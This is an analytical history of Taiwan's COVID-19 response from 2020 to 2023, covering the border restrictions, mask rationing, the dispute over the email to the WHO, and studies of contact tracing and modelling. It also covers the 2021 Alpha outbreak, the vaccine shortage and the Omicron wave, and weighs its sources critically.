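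Also on 20 January, a 55-year-old woman arriving from Wuhan reported fever, cough and shortness of breath at her airport health check. Officials sent her straight to hospital, and tests the next day confirmed her as Taiwan's first case. She said she had worn a mask and stayed in her seat throughout the flight. The other passengers and the crew had to monitor themselves for 14 days, and health staff telephoned them daily. On 23 January the CECC moved to its second level, under the ministry, according to Taiwan CDC's *Press Releases*.

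Entry restrictions followed quickly. The dates below come from a list of measures that Wang and colleagues published with their paper.

| Date in 2020 | Who could no longer enter or stay |
|---|---|
| 22 January | 459 tourists from Wuhan, whose permits officials cancelled |
| 23 January | Residents of Wuhan |
| 26 to 31 January | Chinese tour groups already in Taiwan, beginning with those from Wuhan |
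| 6 February | Chinese nationals, with few exceptions, and all international cruise ships |
| 7 February | Foreigners who had been in China, Hong Kong or Macau in the previous 14 days |
| 11 February | Most residents of Hong Kong and Macau |

These measures would have been expensive mistakes if they had proved unnecessary. Mainland Chinese had made 2.71 million visits to Taiwan in 2019, and some 850,000 Taiwanese lived in China. Universities asked students who had gone home to China for the holidays to return two weeks late. The government extended the school winter break to 25 February and set aside NT$60 billion (about $2 billion) for businesses that the epidemic had hurt. But by then officials knew far more than they had at New Year. China had locked down Wuhan on 23 January, and the WHO had declared an international emergency a week before Taiwan banned most Chinese nationals.

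The timing of Taiwan's measures makes its early action look less like a gamble. For three weeks officials acted on weak evidence, but they chose measures that would have cost little if they were wrong. They took the expensive steps once Taiwan had its own first case and China had admitted the danger. By the end of those three weeks, they had a working test, doctors who knew what to report and a legal category for the disease. The checks they had started on 31 December caught the first patient before she could mix with other people in Taiwan.

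Officials were concentrating on air travel and overlooked a large risk when they let the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* dock at Keelung, near Taipei, on 31 January and allowed its passengers ashore. The ship later turned out to have many infected people on board. The government published 50 places the passengers might have visited and asked people who had met them to watch for symptoms. After 14 days it had found no infections among these contacts.

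By 18 February, fifty days after the PTT post, Taiwan had confirmed 22 cases, five of them acquired on the island, mostly from relatives. It had recorded its first death three days earlier. The WHO counted more than 75,000 cases worldwide.

### Masks

Early on, Taiwan CDC said healthy people needed masks only in hospitals and in crowded, enclosed places. Many people already kept masks at home, a habit that Lin, Braund and colleagues trace to SARS, and others rushed to buy them. The government therefore had to manage more demand for masks than its own advice called for.

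On 22 January the economics ministry said that factories could make 2.44 million masks a day and that daily demand was 1.3 million. Officials nevertheless banned exports two days later, at first for a month, and limited travellers leaving Taiwan to 250 masks each. By 30 January shops were limiting customers to one to three masks, and the next day the government began requisitioning the factories' output. It ordered 60 more production machines, put soldiers on the assembly lines and lowered the price of a mask from NT$8 to NT$6, then to NT$5 (about 17 US cents).

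Taiwan began rationing masks by name on 6 February. Anyone with a National Health Insurance card could buy two a week at a pharmacy, on days set by whether the card number was odd or even. About 3,000 postal workers delivered the masks. The plan allotted 200 adult masks and 50 children's masks a day to each of 6,515 pharmacies and 52 health centers, or about 1.6 million masks a day in all. That was enough for the weekly ration of fewer than six million people, about a quarter of the population. At first, rationing made distribution fairer but did not end the shortage, and production had reached only five million masks a day by 17 February.

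If the virus had faded in February, the government would have bought machines it did not need, and manufacturers would have lost a few weeks of exports. The export ban also hurt foreign buyers, because it kept masks in Taiwan when other countries were running short. On 13 February, Taiwan extended the ban to the end of April.

### The 124 action items

Many accounts of Taiwan's response repeat a figure from Wang and colleagues, who wrote that the CECC produced and carried out "at least 124 action items" between 20 January and 24 February. Their list has 114 main entries, or 126 with the sub-entries under three of them. They probably reached 124 by leaving out two entries that predate this period, the flight checks of 31 December and the wider reporting of 5 January.

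The list is useful as a chronology, but its total is a poor measure of how much Taiwan did. Eighteen of the entries are changes to travel alerts. The rationing scheme counts as five because its rules are listed separately. The ban on Chinese nationals counts no more than police questioning people over a rumour about toilet paper, or Taipei's plan to punish the operators of claw machines (arcade games) who offered masks as prizes or for sale. Some entries, such as figures for daily mask output, are not actions.

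The list also leaves out the inquiries of 31 December, the Wuhan visit and the category 5 listing, all of which mattered. It dates the second-level travel alert to 20 January, four days late, perhaps because Taiwan CDC's English release has that date. Anyone relying on the list alone would conclude that Taiwan did almost nothing until 20 January and then took all its measures at once.

### The email to the WHO

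The email of 31 December became the subject of an international dispute. In March 2020 Taiwan's vice president, the epidemiologist Chen Chien-jen, told the Financial Times that the WHO had failed to pass on Taiwan's warning that the disease could spread between people. The US government repeated the accusation, and President Donald Trump cited the email in a letter threatening to make his suspension of WHO funding permanent. According to Malay Mail (2020), the WHO replied on 10 April that the email did not mention human-to-human transmission and that Taiwan had not answered its request for evidence of any other message.

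The CECC published the email the next day. In four sentences, Taiwan told the WHO that news sources had reported at least seven cases of "atypical pneumonia" in Wuhan and that health authorities there believed the cases were not SARS. It added that samples were still under examination and patients had been "isolated for treatment", and asked for any relevant information.

Taiwan's argument rests on two of those phrases. In China, "atypical pneumonia" commonly means SARS, a contagious disease, according to Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020). The agency also argued that public health professionals would know that doctors isolate patients because they may be infectious. "If being treated in isolation is not a warning, then what is?" the health minister, Chen Shih-chung, asked at a press conference. With no cases in Taiwan, the agency could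 not state outright that the disease was spreading between people.

The first phrase is weak evidence, because the email went on to say that the authorities believed the cases were not SARS. The second is stronger evidence, but experts who spoke to TIME disagreed about it. Some said doctors assume atypical pneumonia is communicable. Others said isolation is a sensible precaution with any unknown pathogen and doesn't show that the pathogen spreads.

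The WHO also disputed the timing of the email. Its spokesman Tarik Jasarevic told TIME that the email arrived after Wuhan's announcement, whereas Taiwan's official timeline lists it with the 8 a.m. inquiry to Beijing. Since the email mentions "at least seven" cases, not Wuhan's 27, its author probably wrote it before seeing the announcement, though this doesn't establish when the WHO received it. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that Taiwan's email was not the first, according to Philstar (2020). Another WHO spokesman told TIME that a regional bloc's health authority and one other country had also asked about the outbreak that day. According to the WHO's timeline, republished by its regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2020), the WHO's China office found the announcement on Wuhan's website.

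The WHO is right that the email was worded as a request for information, and readers had to infer any warning. It left out the most alarming material Lo had seen that morning, the laboratory result and the doctor's message about SARS. According to The Irish Times' *Coronavirus*, Taiwan later said its doctors had heard from Chinese colleagues in December that medical workers were falling ill. The email did not mention this either, though it would have been strong evidence of contagion. In March, according to DT Next, Taiwan said it had asked the WHO whether the disease could spread between people, but the email contains no such question.

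A blunter email might have changed little, since the WHO already knew about the outbreak and asked China for information the next day. The stronger criticism of the WHO concerns mid-January. On 14 January one of its epidemiologists said limited human-to-human transmission was possible, but later that day the WHO said there was "no clear evidence" of it. Two days later Taiwan publicly reported what its doctors had learned in Wuhan. Taiwan CDC told TIME that it had also sent a summary of the visit to "like-minded countries", which it declined to name.

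### SARS, distrust and exclusion

Taiwan's officials have given three reasons for their speed: the memory of SARS, distrust of Beijing and exclusion from the WHO. The reasons overlap, because in 2003 Chinese authorities had tried to conceal SARS and outside help had reached Taiwan late. SARS may therefore have affected the later response through distrust and exclusion too. But both also have political causes unrelated to disease. Taiwan lost its observer status at the WHO's annual assembly after 2016 because of a change of president.

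Taiwan's experience of SARS best explains why officials recognised the danger and had a routine ready. Lo told CNA that the word "SARS" in the post was enough to get his attention, and the Ministry of Health and Welfare's official timeline describes the flight checks as standard operating procedure. But some of the credit belongs to Li, who had used the word himself. A hospital doctor's message reporting seven cases of SARS would have worried health officials in many countries.

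Distrust does not explain Taiwan's actions on the first day as well. Joseph Wu, the foreign minister, told TIME that Taiwan began to prepare because neither the WHO nor the Chinese agency had given satisfactory answers. But Taiwan announced the flight checks on the day it sent its questions, so officials had at most a few hours to wait for answers. *Onboard quarantine of direct flights from Wuhan*, an entry in INGSA's policy tracker, gives China's confirmation of the pneumonia as the reason for the checks, which means officials were acting on Chinese information. Lo said that Taiwan was "fifty percent trusting" of what China released, because the WHO had repeated it. Distrust better explains the decision to send doctors to Wuhan and the doctors' repeated questions there.

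Exclusion from the WHO probably most affected how Taiwan looked for information. Lo told TIME that officials always suspected they had missed something important, so they searched social media instead of relying on other countries' goodwill. He suggested that exclusion had been a blessing in disguise. But exclusion cannot explain the email if WHO members sent similar questions the same day.

Taiwan's exposure to travel from China gave it a reason to act apart from its experience of SARS. Besides the regular traffic, Taiwan expected many of its citizens to come home from China for the presidential election on 11 January and the Lunar New Year two weeks later. Any competent health agency in that position would have watched Wuhan closely. Without SARS, Taiwan might still have checked the flights, though perhaps some days later and with less practised staff.

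### How far later testimony can be trusted

Most of the officials' explanations date from April 2020 or later. By then Taiwan's success was clear, and its government was using it to argue for a place in the WHO. Officials had reasons to present their first decisions as more deliberate than they were, and people tend to remember their decisions that way even when they don't intend to mislead. Some errors are trivial, such as the statement by Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, that the flight checks began on 1 January.

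A larger discrepancy concerns what officials believed. Taiwan CDC said in its April statement that the measures of 31 December rested on the assumption that the disease was already spreading between people. But at the time, Chou called the checks routine and Lo repeated Wuhan's statement that there was no sign of such spread. On 6 January the agency advised travellers to wear a mask if they had symptoms, but much of its advice was about avoiding poultry and wild birds. A slide by Wang (2020), lead author of the paper on the 124 action items, lists human-to-human transmission as "unknown" when screening began. Still, officials may have played down their fears to prevent panic, and checking passengers for fever makes most sense if they might infect others. The documents support the weaker claim that officials thought contagion was possible and took precautions against it.

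The testimony is more reliable as evidence that people were thinking about SARS. PTT users asked that night whether it had returned, and reporters put the rumour to Taiwan CDC the same day, so officials did not add the comparison afterwards. But this does not show that officials acted because of SARS. At the briefing on 31 December, Lo brought up SARS to say that the new outbreak was probably something else.

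Taiwan CDC's records of earlier alerts would be better evidence of the influence of SARS than interviews, because officials cannot know what they would have done if the 2003 epidemic had never happened. Between 2005 and 2019 the agency's staff must have seen many rumours of strange illnesses in China. The records could show how often they wrote to Beijing or boarded arriving planes to check passengers over an outbreak that proved minor. If they did so regularly, the response on 31 December owed more to routine than to Lo's judgement that morning.

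## What the case data and models show for 2020

In January 2020, researchers at Johns Hopkins University forecast how many infected travellers would arrive at airports around the world as the Wuhan outbreak spread. Lin, Braund and colleagues report that the forecast ranked Taiwan second outside China for imported cases. In *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread*, Lo, Wang and colleagues (2021) write that it ranked Taiwan as the second most affected country. That is a stronger claim, because a forecast of imported cases doesn't predict how far the virus will spread after infected travellers arrive.

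By 30 November 2020, Taiwan had confirmed 679 cases and seven deaths, while the world had counted 60 million cases and 1.4 million deaths. Of those infected in Taiwan's count, 588 had caught the virus abroad and 55 in Taiwan. The other 36 were crew members of a navy supply ship, whom Lo and colleagues count separately. *Effectiveness of Epidemic Preventive Policies and Hospital Strategies in Combating COVID-19 Outbreak* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports 766 cases by 20 December, or 32 per million people. It puts Japan's rate at about 50 times Taiwan's and South Korea's at 32 times.

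| Period in 2020 | Infected abroad | Infected in Taiwan | Navy crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January to 8 February | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 February to 3 March | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| Wave that peaked in mid-March | 257 | 23 | 0 |
| Wave that peaked in mid-April | 73 | 9 | 36 |
| 8 May to 20 December | 326 | 0 | 0 |

Up to 3 March, while China was the main danger, Taiwan found only 19 imported cases. The large wave of imported cases came later, mostly from North America and Europe, and a forecast of spread from Wuhan did not cover it. Any explanation therefore has to account for both why so few infected people seem to have come from China and why the hundreds who came from elsewhere caused so little spread.

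### Travel from China before the outbreak

Part of the answer to the first question is a travel restriction unrelated to health policy. From 1 August 2019, Beijing stopped individual tourists from visiting Taiwan and allowed only tour groups, as part of its effort to isolate President Tsai Ing-wen. Visits from the mainland were down 46% from a year earlier in September and 52.5% in October, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Set for First Tourist Drop Since 2003 After Chinese Mainland Ban* (2019). They were down 55.3% in December, according to Lin's *Taiwan Reports Record-High Arrivals Despite Chinese Travel Ban* (2020).

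Chinese visits to Taiwan collapsed later in 2019, but the annual total of 2.71 million was still 0.5% higher than in 2018 (Shan, 2020, *International visitor numbers rose 7% in 2019*) because the year had started strongly. Anyone who estimated Taiwan's exposure from the annual figure, or from an earlier year's flights, would have expected far more Chinese tourists in January 2020 than came.

The ban did not stop Taiwanese people from coming home. Tan and colleagues count 404,000 Taiwanese who commuted to and from China in 2019, and about 230,000 arrivals from China over the Lunar New Year holiday. The first confirmed patient was one of these returning workers. Fewer tourists probably meant fewer infected arrivals in January, and Taiwan's health officials deserve no credit for that. But the ban cannot explain what happened in March, when most infected travellers came from other continents.

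### Joining the records

Much of the praise for Taiwan's response concerns its use of data. Hospitals and clinics can use a patient's National Health Insurance card to open a shared online record of diagnoses, tests and medicines. They must send their claims to the insurer within 24 hours, so the central database is only about a day out of date.

In late January the CECC had the insurer add travel histories from the immigration authorities to its system, which took a few days. Doctors then saw a warning when a patient who had recently been to an affected area made an appointment or handed over their insurance card. Officials later added the names of people who had been in contact with known or suspected cases. Lin, Braund and colleagues note that data flowed only from other departments into the insurance system, and that nobody outside the health system could see medical records.

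This addressed a specific weakness of 2003, when, according to Lo and colleagues, infected people hid their travel history and hospitals had no way to check it. But the insurer had created the card to prevent misuse of medical services and make prescribing safer. Most of the system was built after SARS, but not because of it. SARS may explain why officials thought of using the records this way, but they could do so in a few days only because the system already existed.

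The second set of links, from the airport to the traveller's home, worked badly at first. Staff had to identify who needed quarantine among about 70,000 arrivals a day. They wrote the details on paper and then typed them in. The information went through the health and interior ministries and the local government before it reached the head of the traveller's village or neighbourhood. Addresses and telephone numbers were often wrong or late.

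By mid-February officials had a replacement system, which had taken two weeks to plan and build. Travellers scanned a code before departure and filled in a form on their phones. The system matched the form with immigration and household records and sent it directly to the local official who would check on the traveller. If someone broke quarantine, the CECC had the telephone company text them to go back. After Taiwan extended quarantine to all arrivals in March, local officials were watching up to 50,000 people at a time. Lo and colleagues report penalties for 720 of 175,720 people, or 0.4%, though this counts only those officials caught.

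Quarantining travellers detected far more infections in 2020 than in 2003, when it detected no laboratory-confirmed SARS cases. Of the 588 people who had caught COVID-19 abroad by the end of November, 232 tested positive on arrival and another 207 during home quarantine. Quarantining travellers had looked like the most wasteful policy after SARS, but it was one of the most useful against COVID-19. The virus was much more common abroad than SARS had been, and many infected travellers still felt well when they landed.

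### Case 19

In early February, doctors looking for COVID-19 relied heavily on a patient's travel history or contact with a known case, so they could miss patients who had neither. On 12 February, Taiwan CDC decided to search for these patients among people whose illness influenza would have explained but who had recently tested negative for it. Some had what looked like severe complications of influenza, while others had been part of a cluster of similar illness or had pneumonia that did not respond to treatment.

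The insurance database yielded 113 such patients, and laboratories tested them for the new virus. The one who tested positive became Taiwan's 19th confirmed case on 15 February and died that evening, the island's first death from the disease. Investigators tested dozens of his relatives and other contacts. His brother, who had no symptoms, tested positive the same day, and two more relatives with mild symptoms tested positive within two days. The other close contacts tested negative and spent 14 days in quarantine, while hundreds of people with looser links monitored their own health. Investigators combined several departments' records with interviews and eventually traced the infection to a passenger who had returned from China.

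Lin, Braund and colleagues argue that without the database these infections would have gone undetected. That seems right in the short term, though a growing cluster might have been found later in some other way. In 2003 patients with no known contact waited for a committee to classify them, whereas in 2020 officials searched for such patients and found one three days after planning the search.

Case 19 is also evidence that the early measures missed some infections. An infected traveller had passed through the border, and at least four people had caught the virus before anyone noticed. Doctors identified the patient only on the day he died. The 112 negative results are reassuring because these were the people most likely to have an overlooked infection. But one positive in 113 tests is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5% among such patients.

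### Who infected whom

In *Contact Tracing Assessment of COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in Taiwan*, Cheng, Jian and colleagues (2020) used contact tracers' records to study how the virus spread. They followed Taiwan's first 100 confirmed cases, from 15 January to 18 March, and their 2,761 close contacts. A close contact was someone who had spent more than 15 minutes face to face with a patient without suitable protection. In hospitals, anyone who had come within two metres counted, however briefly. All close contacts went into quarantine for 14 days after their last exposure.

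Tracers found 23 infections among the contacts. The analysis excludes one person whose recorded exposure came after their symptoms began. The remaining 22 are 0.8% of the contacts, and 18 of them had symptoms. The risk of symptomatic infection was about 5% for relatives, whether or not they shared a home with the patient, 0.9% for contacts in hospitals and clinics, and 0.1% for other contacts, such as friends and fellow passengers.

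All 22 infected contacts had first met the patient before the sixth day of the patient's symptoms. Of the 852 contacts first exposed on day six or later, none caught the virus. Of the 299 people who met the patient only before symptoms began, two (0.7%) fell ill, the same rate as for everyone else. Cheng and colleagues contrast this early transmission with SARS, where the risk of transmission stayed low until after the fifth day of symptoms.

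This difference limited how much experience of SARS could help. In 2003, health workers who isolated a patient within a few days of the first symptoms could expect to prevent most of the infections that patient would have caused. In 2020, isolating a patient that quickly would often have been too late. Quarantining contacts before they felt ill became much more valuable, and checking for fever became less valuable.

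The study probably undercounts infections. Tracers did not look systematically for people whom patients had met before falling ill, and they tested contacts without symptoms only in households and hospitals. Contacts exposed early were also more likely to be family members, so some of the apparent effect of timing may come from living with the patient. However, the pattern remained when Cheng and colleagues separated contacts by setting.

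### Modelling the two kinds of measures

The same research group then asked which measures had contained the virus. In *Comparison of Estimated Effectiveness of Case-Based and Population-Based Interventions on COVID-19 Containment*, Ng, Cheng and colleagues (2021) separate case-based measures (finding and isolating patients, and tracing and quarantining their contacts) from population-based measures such as masks, hygiene and distancing. They judge both by their effect on the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. An outbreak tends to grow if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

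Taiwan introduced control measures too early for anyone to measure what its reproduction number would have been without them, so Ng and colleagues assumed 2.5, similar to estimates from Hong Kong. They simulated chains of infection one person at a time. For each infected person, the model draws the number of people they would infect and the time of each infection. It cancels any infection that would occur after the person spreading it had gone into isolation or quarantine.

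Ng and colleagues took the main timings for their model from data on 158 Taiwanese cases. Patients were isolated an average of five days after their symptoms began, and an estimated 55% of transmission happened before symptoms. The model also assumed that health workers detected 95% of cases and found 90% of contacts, and that 40% of infected people never had symptoms and were half as infectious as others.

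Running the model forward from a starting number of 2.5 gives the effect of case-based measures. For population-based measures, the researchers worked backwards, searching for the starting number that would produce clusters as small as Taiwan's after isolation and quarantine. The last column below shows the model's projection if 100 infected people enter the community.

| Measures in place | Reproduction number | Range | New cases a day after 60 days |
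|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 (assumed) | 2 to 3 | |
| Case-based only | 1.53 | 1.50 to 1.57 | 37,631 |
| Population-based only | 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.58 | 481 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.89 | 1.7 |

Neither kind of measure was enough alone. Case-based measures left the reproduction number above 1 for every starting value between 2 and 3, even with the very efficient tracing assumed in the model. Quarantining contacts lowered the number more than isolation or tracing without quarantine, and shortening quarantine from 14 days to seven would have raised it only from 1.53 to 1.61. The gap between 37,631 and 481 is surprisingly large for such similar reproduction numbers, probably because isolation and quarantine prevent mainly the later infections, so the remaining chains of transmission move faster.

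The estimate for population-based measures is the least certain of the three. It was calculated by working backwards, so it includes everything other than isolation, tracing and quarantine that slowed the virus, including any local conditions that made 2.5 too high a starting number for Taiwan. These measures cut transmission by 35% if the true starting number was 2, and by 57% if it was 3.

Ng and colleagues therefore checked the result against influenza, for which nobody was tracing contacts. Influenza's reproduction number fell from 1.07 on 21 January to 0.57 afterwards, a drop of 47%, close to the 48% they had estimated for COVID-19. Severe influenza fell by 69%. Influenza declines at the end of every winter, but in 2020 it did so earlier than in the two previous seasons.

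They also estimated the combined reproduction number, R, by a simpler method. When R is below 1, the average cluster has 1/(1 − R) members, so R can be calculated from the average cluster size. This gave 0.62, or between two and three people per cluster, whereas the other estimate, 0.85, would mean nearly seven. The ranges around the two estimates do not overlap, so the precise value is doubtful, but the main conclusion depends only on R being below 1, and both estimates are.

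In the model, if 100 infected people are in the community, population-based measures must bring the reproduction number below 1.2 for a 90% chance that the outbreak dies out. The best estimate for Taiwan was 1.30, slightly above that threshold. Border controls and the fall in Chinese tourism improved the odds by reducing the number of infected arrivals, but the model leaves out border controls, so it can't be used to estimate how much they helped.

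Taiwan CDC staff co-wrote both this study and the contact-tracing study, so they were partly assessing their own agency's work. Their conclusion that tracing alone would have failed is not especially flattering to the agency.

### The missing comparison with a Taiwan without SARS

These studies make a good case that Taiwan's measures cut transmission, but they cannot show that SARS caused the measures. Ng and colleagues compare Taiwan with a hypothetical Taiwan that did nothing, and their model would give the same reproduction numbers wherever officials had learned their methods. Testing the claim about SARS would require a comparison with a Taiwan that never had the 2003 epidemic. Officials there would still have used isolation, tracing and quarantine, which are standard methods, but perhaps later or less thoroughly.

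SARS more plausibly explains the public's behaviour than the databases. The government had issued no general advice on distancing during the period Cheng and colleagues studied, but people chose to move about less. Many already had masks at home. If memories of 2003 prompted this caution, SARS contributed to a part of the response that mattered at least as much as tracing. But the news from Wuhan was frightening by itself, and neither infection counts nor movement data can separate the two motives.

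### Infections that nobody found

All of this assumes that Taiwan's counts were roughly right, but there is some reason to doubt them because Taiwan tested little. By 20 December, laboratories had run 119,405 tests, about 5,000 per million people. *Variation in human mobility and its impact* notes that some studies of the early pandemic suggested as many as two-thirds of imported cases worldwide went undetected, and case 19 shows that Taiwan missed at least one.

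Still, large hidden spread is very unlikely. The same paper reports that investigators had linked 52 of the 55 local cases to an imported or otherwise known case, leaving three of unknown origin. Taiwan then went 252 days, from 12 April to 20 December, without a confirmed local infection. Isolation and quarantine would not have slowed an undetected chain of infections. At a reproduction number of 1.30 and about six days between one infection and the next, a chain that did not die out early by chance would have grown by a factor of tens of thousands over those months, and hospitals would have noticed.

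Antibody surveys, which test blood for signs of past infection, are less decisive at such low levels. If researchers tested 5,000 people chosen at random and found no antibodies, the true number of past infections in a population of 23.6 million could still be as high as about 14,000. If the test wrongly gave a positive result for one uninfected person in 500, a survey of the same size would produce about ten false positives, which would falsely suggest about 47,000 infections. Such a survey could rule out an epidemic like those in Europe, but it would be too imprecise to confirm a count of 679.

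Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years, does not depend on testing for the virus. Taiwan registered about 173,000 deaths in 2020, slightly fewer than in 2019, so an unnoticed epidemic that killed thousands is unlikely. A few hundred missed COVID-19 deaths could still fall within the ordinary variation from year to year, particularly because the masks and caution that slowed COVID-19 also prevented deaths from influenza.

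## How the system performed from 2021 to 2023

Taiwan went into 2021 with much the same laws and command structure as the year before. The health minister, Chen Shih-chung, still led the CECC, with the backing of the president and the premier, according to NDU Press (2022). But the system built after SARS now had to deal with new variants that spread faster, and governments had to buy vaccines and persuade people to take them.

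### A short quarantine for pilots

Wu (2021) reports in *Taiwan struggles with testing backlog amid largest outbreak* that Taiwan had recorded only 1,128 cases and 12 deaths until May 2021. Airline pilots had to quarantine for only three days, instead of the usual two weeks, and could leave without a negative test. In April a cluster of infections appeared among China Airlines pilots, then among staff at the hotel where flight crews quarantined, and then among the staff's families. The hotel, at Taoyuan airport, had broken the rules by housing local guests as well as quarantined crews, according to *Taiwan ended third COVID-19 community outbreak as forecasted*.

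Alpha, a variant first found in Britain, caused the outbreak that followed. The same paper cites an estimate, based on infections within households, that Alpha's basic reproduction number was 57% higher than earlier strains'. In *The emergence and successful elimination of SARS-CoV-2 dominant strains*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2023) compared 101 Alpha genomes from Taiwan and found that the variant had entered several times but one strain came to dominate.

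The virus reached Wanhua, an old district of Taipei with more than 100 "tea houses", some of which offer hostess services at night. Customers and staff were often unwilling to tell officials where they had been or whom they had met. By 20 May investigators had linked 299 cases to the district, according to Global Voices' *A new COVID-19 wave overwhelms pandemic-conscious Taiwan* (2021).

The infections had been spreading undetected for some time. *Transmission Dynamics and Effectiveness of Control Measures during COVID-19 Surge, Taiwan* (Akhmetzhanov, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that people who fell ill in the first week of May waited nearly ten days for a confirmed diagnosis, compared with three or four days for those who fell ill later. *New Surveillance Metrics for Alerting Community-Acquired Outbreaks of Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Variants* tested a statistical alarm on past data and found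 that it would have gone off in early May, when local cases passed 20 against an expected five.

Officials had the legal power to quarantine pilots for two weeks but chose not to, much as the authorities in 2003 had a rule on isolation wards but failed to enforce it.

### Tests, tracers and beds

Throughout 2020 the government tested only people with symptoms or a known exposure. It relied on PCR tests, which need a laboratory, and discouraged rapid tests, which are cheaper and faster but less accurate. This policy was reasonable when Taiwan had few infections, but it became a serious weakness in May 2021, when confirmed cases rose to about 300 a day.

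The CECC told Wu that Taiwan's 141 designated laboratories could process 30,000 PCR tests a day, but it would not say how many they were processing. One laboratory in New Taipei, the city surrounding Taipei, received 400 samples in a day but could process about 120. Taiwanese companies had been making rapid tests since early 2020 and selling most of them abroad. Taipei's mayor, Ko Wen-je, found six of these companies by searching Google, and the Taipei government bought 250,000 kits.

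The old policy was failing, but Chen Chien-jen, the former vice president who had helped to fight SARS in 2003, defended it to Wu as "more efficient, effective and accurate".

Contact tracing was also understaffed. The head of Taipei's health department told The Reporter, an investigative outlet cited by Global Voices, that the city's tracing team had fewer than ten members. Tracers across Taiwan nevertheless identified 600,000 people who had to quarantine.

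Hospitals came close to their limits in Taipei but not everywhere. On 25 May, Hioe (2021) reported that 268 of Taiwan's 1,027 negative-pressure isolation wards were vacant, but only 28 of the vacant wards were in Taipei and New Taipei. The CECC then mobilised the network of contingency hospitals set up after SARS. On 29 May, Hioe reported that 520 of the network's 1,092 beds were occupied. Hospitals also postponed non-urgent treatment and began testing patients before admission.

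Infection control inside hospitals worked much better than in 2003. Yang and colleagues attribute 244 of the outbreak's 14,311 local infections, or 1.7%, to health care, whereas 56% of probable SARS cases were hospital-related. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the reforms, since COVID-19 spreads more easily outside hospitals than SARS did and many infections in 2021 had no known source. Still, there was no repeat of the Hoping outbreak, even though far more infected people were arriving at hospitals.

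### How the outbreak ended

Taiwan had a four-level alert system. Level 3 closed entertainment venues and banned gatherings of five or more people indoors or ten or more outdoors. It stopped short of a lockdown. Akhmetzhanov and colleagues estimated the reproduction number at each stage:

| Measures in force | From | Reproduction number | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Level 2 | | 2.85 | 2.51 to 3.26 |
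| Level 2 | 11 May | 2.40 | 1.99 to 2.86 |
| Level 3 in Taipei and New Taipei | 15 May | 1.59 | 1.30 to 1.90 |
| Level 3 nationwide | 19 May | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.95 |
| No dining in, and working from home | 29 May | 0.65 | 0.57 to 0.74 |

The first three steps came within eight days, and frightened people were changing their behaviour anyway, so the table cannot show what each step achieved. The overall fall is much harder to dispute, and it fits the 2020 finding that tracing had to be combined with population-wide measures.

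In the model, introducing Level 3 three days later would have roughly doubled the number of cases, from 12,500 to 23,900, and introducing it three days earlier would have roughly halved it, to 6,400. These estimates have wide ranges, but even a short delay leads to many more cases when an epidemic is growing this fast.

Taipei began mass PCR testing on 22 June and sent infected people without symptoms to quarantine hotels to keep them from infecting their families. Level 3 ended on 26 July, according to *Exploring the COVID-19 Pandemic as a Catalyst for Behavior Change*, and the outbreak was over by early September. In June, health workers had also stopped a separate cluster of the even more contagious Delta variant at 17 cases. The system could still eliminate the virus, even though less than 1% of the population had been vaccinated when the outbreak began.

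The outbreak killed 779 of the 14,442 people with confirmed infections, or 5.4%. The death toll was more than ten times the 73 deaths among confirmed SARS patients in 2003. About 80% of the dead were over 64. Taiwan could have vaccinated most of them by then if it had had enough doses.

### The vaccine shortage

Vaccination began on 22 March 2021 with health workers. Talks to buy vaccines from Taiwanese manufacturers had started only at the end of 2020, according to Hioe. Chunhuei Chi, a professor of global health, told the New Statesman (2021) that the long period without local infections had made vaccination seem less urgent. The public felt less urgency for the same reason, and reports of rare side effects from the AstraZeneca vaccine put more people off. Demand rose sharply once the outbreak began, but by then little vaccine was available.

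The political dispute centred on the vaccine from the German company BioNTech. In May 2021 President Tsai said China had blocked Taiwan's attempt to buy it. Fosun, a Shanghai company, held the rights to sell the vaccine in China and Taiwan. Beijing denied interfering and said Taiwan could buy from Fosun. Opposition politicians accused the government of holding back imports to protect local vaccine developers. In July two Taiwanese technology companies, TSMC and Foxconn, agreed to buy ten million doses through Fosun and donate them. The distrust of Beijing that had helped Taiwan ask good questions in January 2020 made it harder to obtain a vaccine with a Chinese distributor.

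Japan and the United States sent emergency supplies in the meantime. BloombergQuint's *An Unusually Deadly Outbreak in Taiwan Was Driven By Complacency* (2021) reports that by the time deaths were tailing off, over 60% of people aged 65 or older had received a vaccine, but only 27.4% of the whole population had received at least one dose.

Taiwan could not have avoided the vaccine shortage entirely, because supplies were scarce worldwide and it had little diplomatic influence. But its success in 2020 contributed to both the delay in buying vaccines and the public's lack of interest in them.

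### Omicron and the end of containment

Health workers contained the first local clusters of Omicron, according to *Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan*. On 1 March 2022 the government began to relax its rules, citing the variant's features, vaccination rates, hospital capacity and what other countries were doing. From April, Omicron spread across the island. In May officials scaled back contact tracing and began to accept a positive rapid test, confirmed by a health professional, from people in isolation or quarantine.

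Infections peaked in late May 2022, when about one person in 40 tested positive in one week. A second wave peaked in October, when Taiwan ended quarantine for travellers. By 25 April 2023, Taiwan had recorded 10,239,998 cases, equal to 44% of the population, and 19,005 deaths. About 96% of those deaths came after the 2021 outbreak.

By 2 May 2022, 80.2% of the population had received two vaccine doses and 60.1% a booster, but coverage was lower among the people most likely to die. Lin, Hsu and colleagues cite the disproportionate number of unvaccinated older people as one reason for the deaths that spring (*Assessing Excess Mortality of Baby Boomers from the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2024). Few residents had immunity from earlier infection.

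Hospitals were also short of staff, and many staff were ill. In May and June 2022, 30% of excess deaths were not recorded as COVID-19 deaths. Lin, Hsu and colleagues attributed these mainly to patients being unable to get care for other conditions, although some may have been COVID-19 deaths that doctors missed.

Taiwan was one of the safest places in the world for two years, but by the end of 2022 it had a higher COVID-19 death rate than South Korea or Japan. It had recorded 65.8 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 61.5 in South Korea and 45.0 in Japan, according to *Lessons learned from Taiwan’s response to the COVID-19 pandemic* by Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues (2024). They think the government eased restrictions without a clear plan for the transition.

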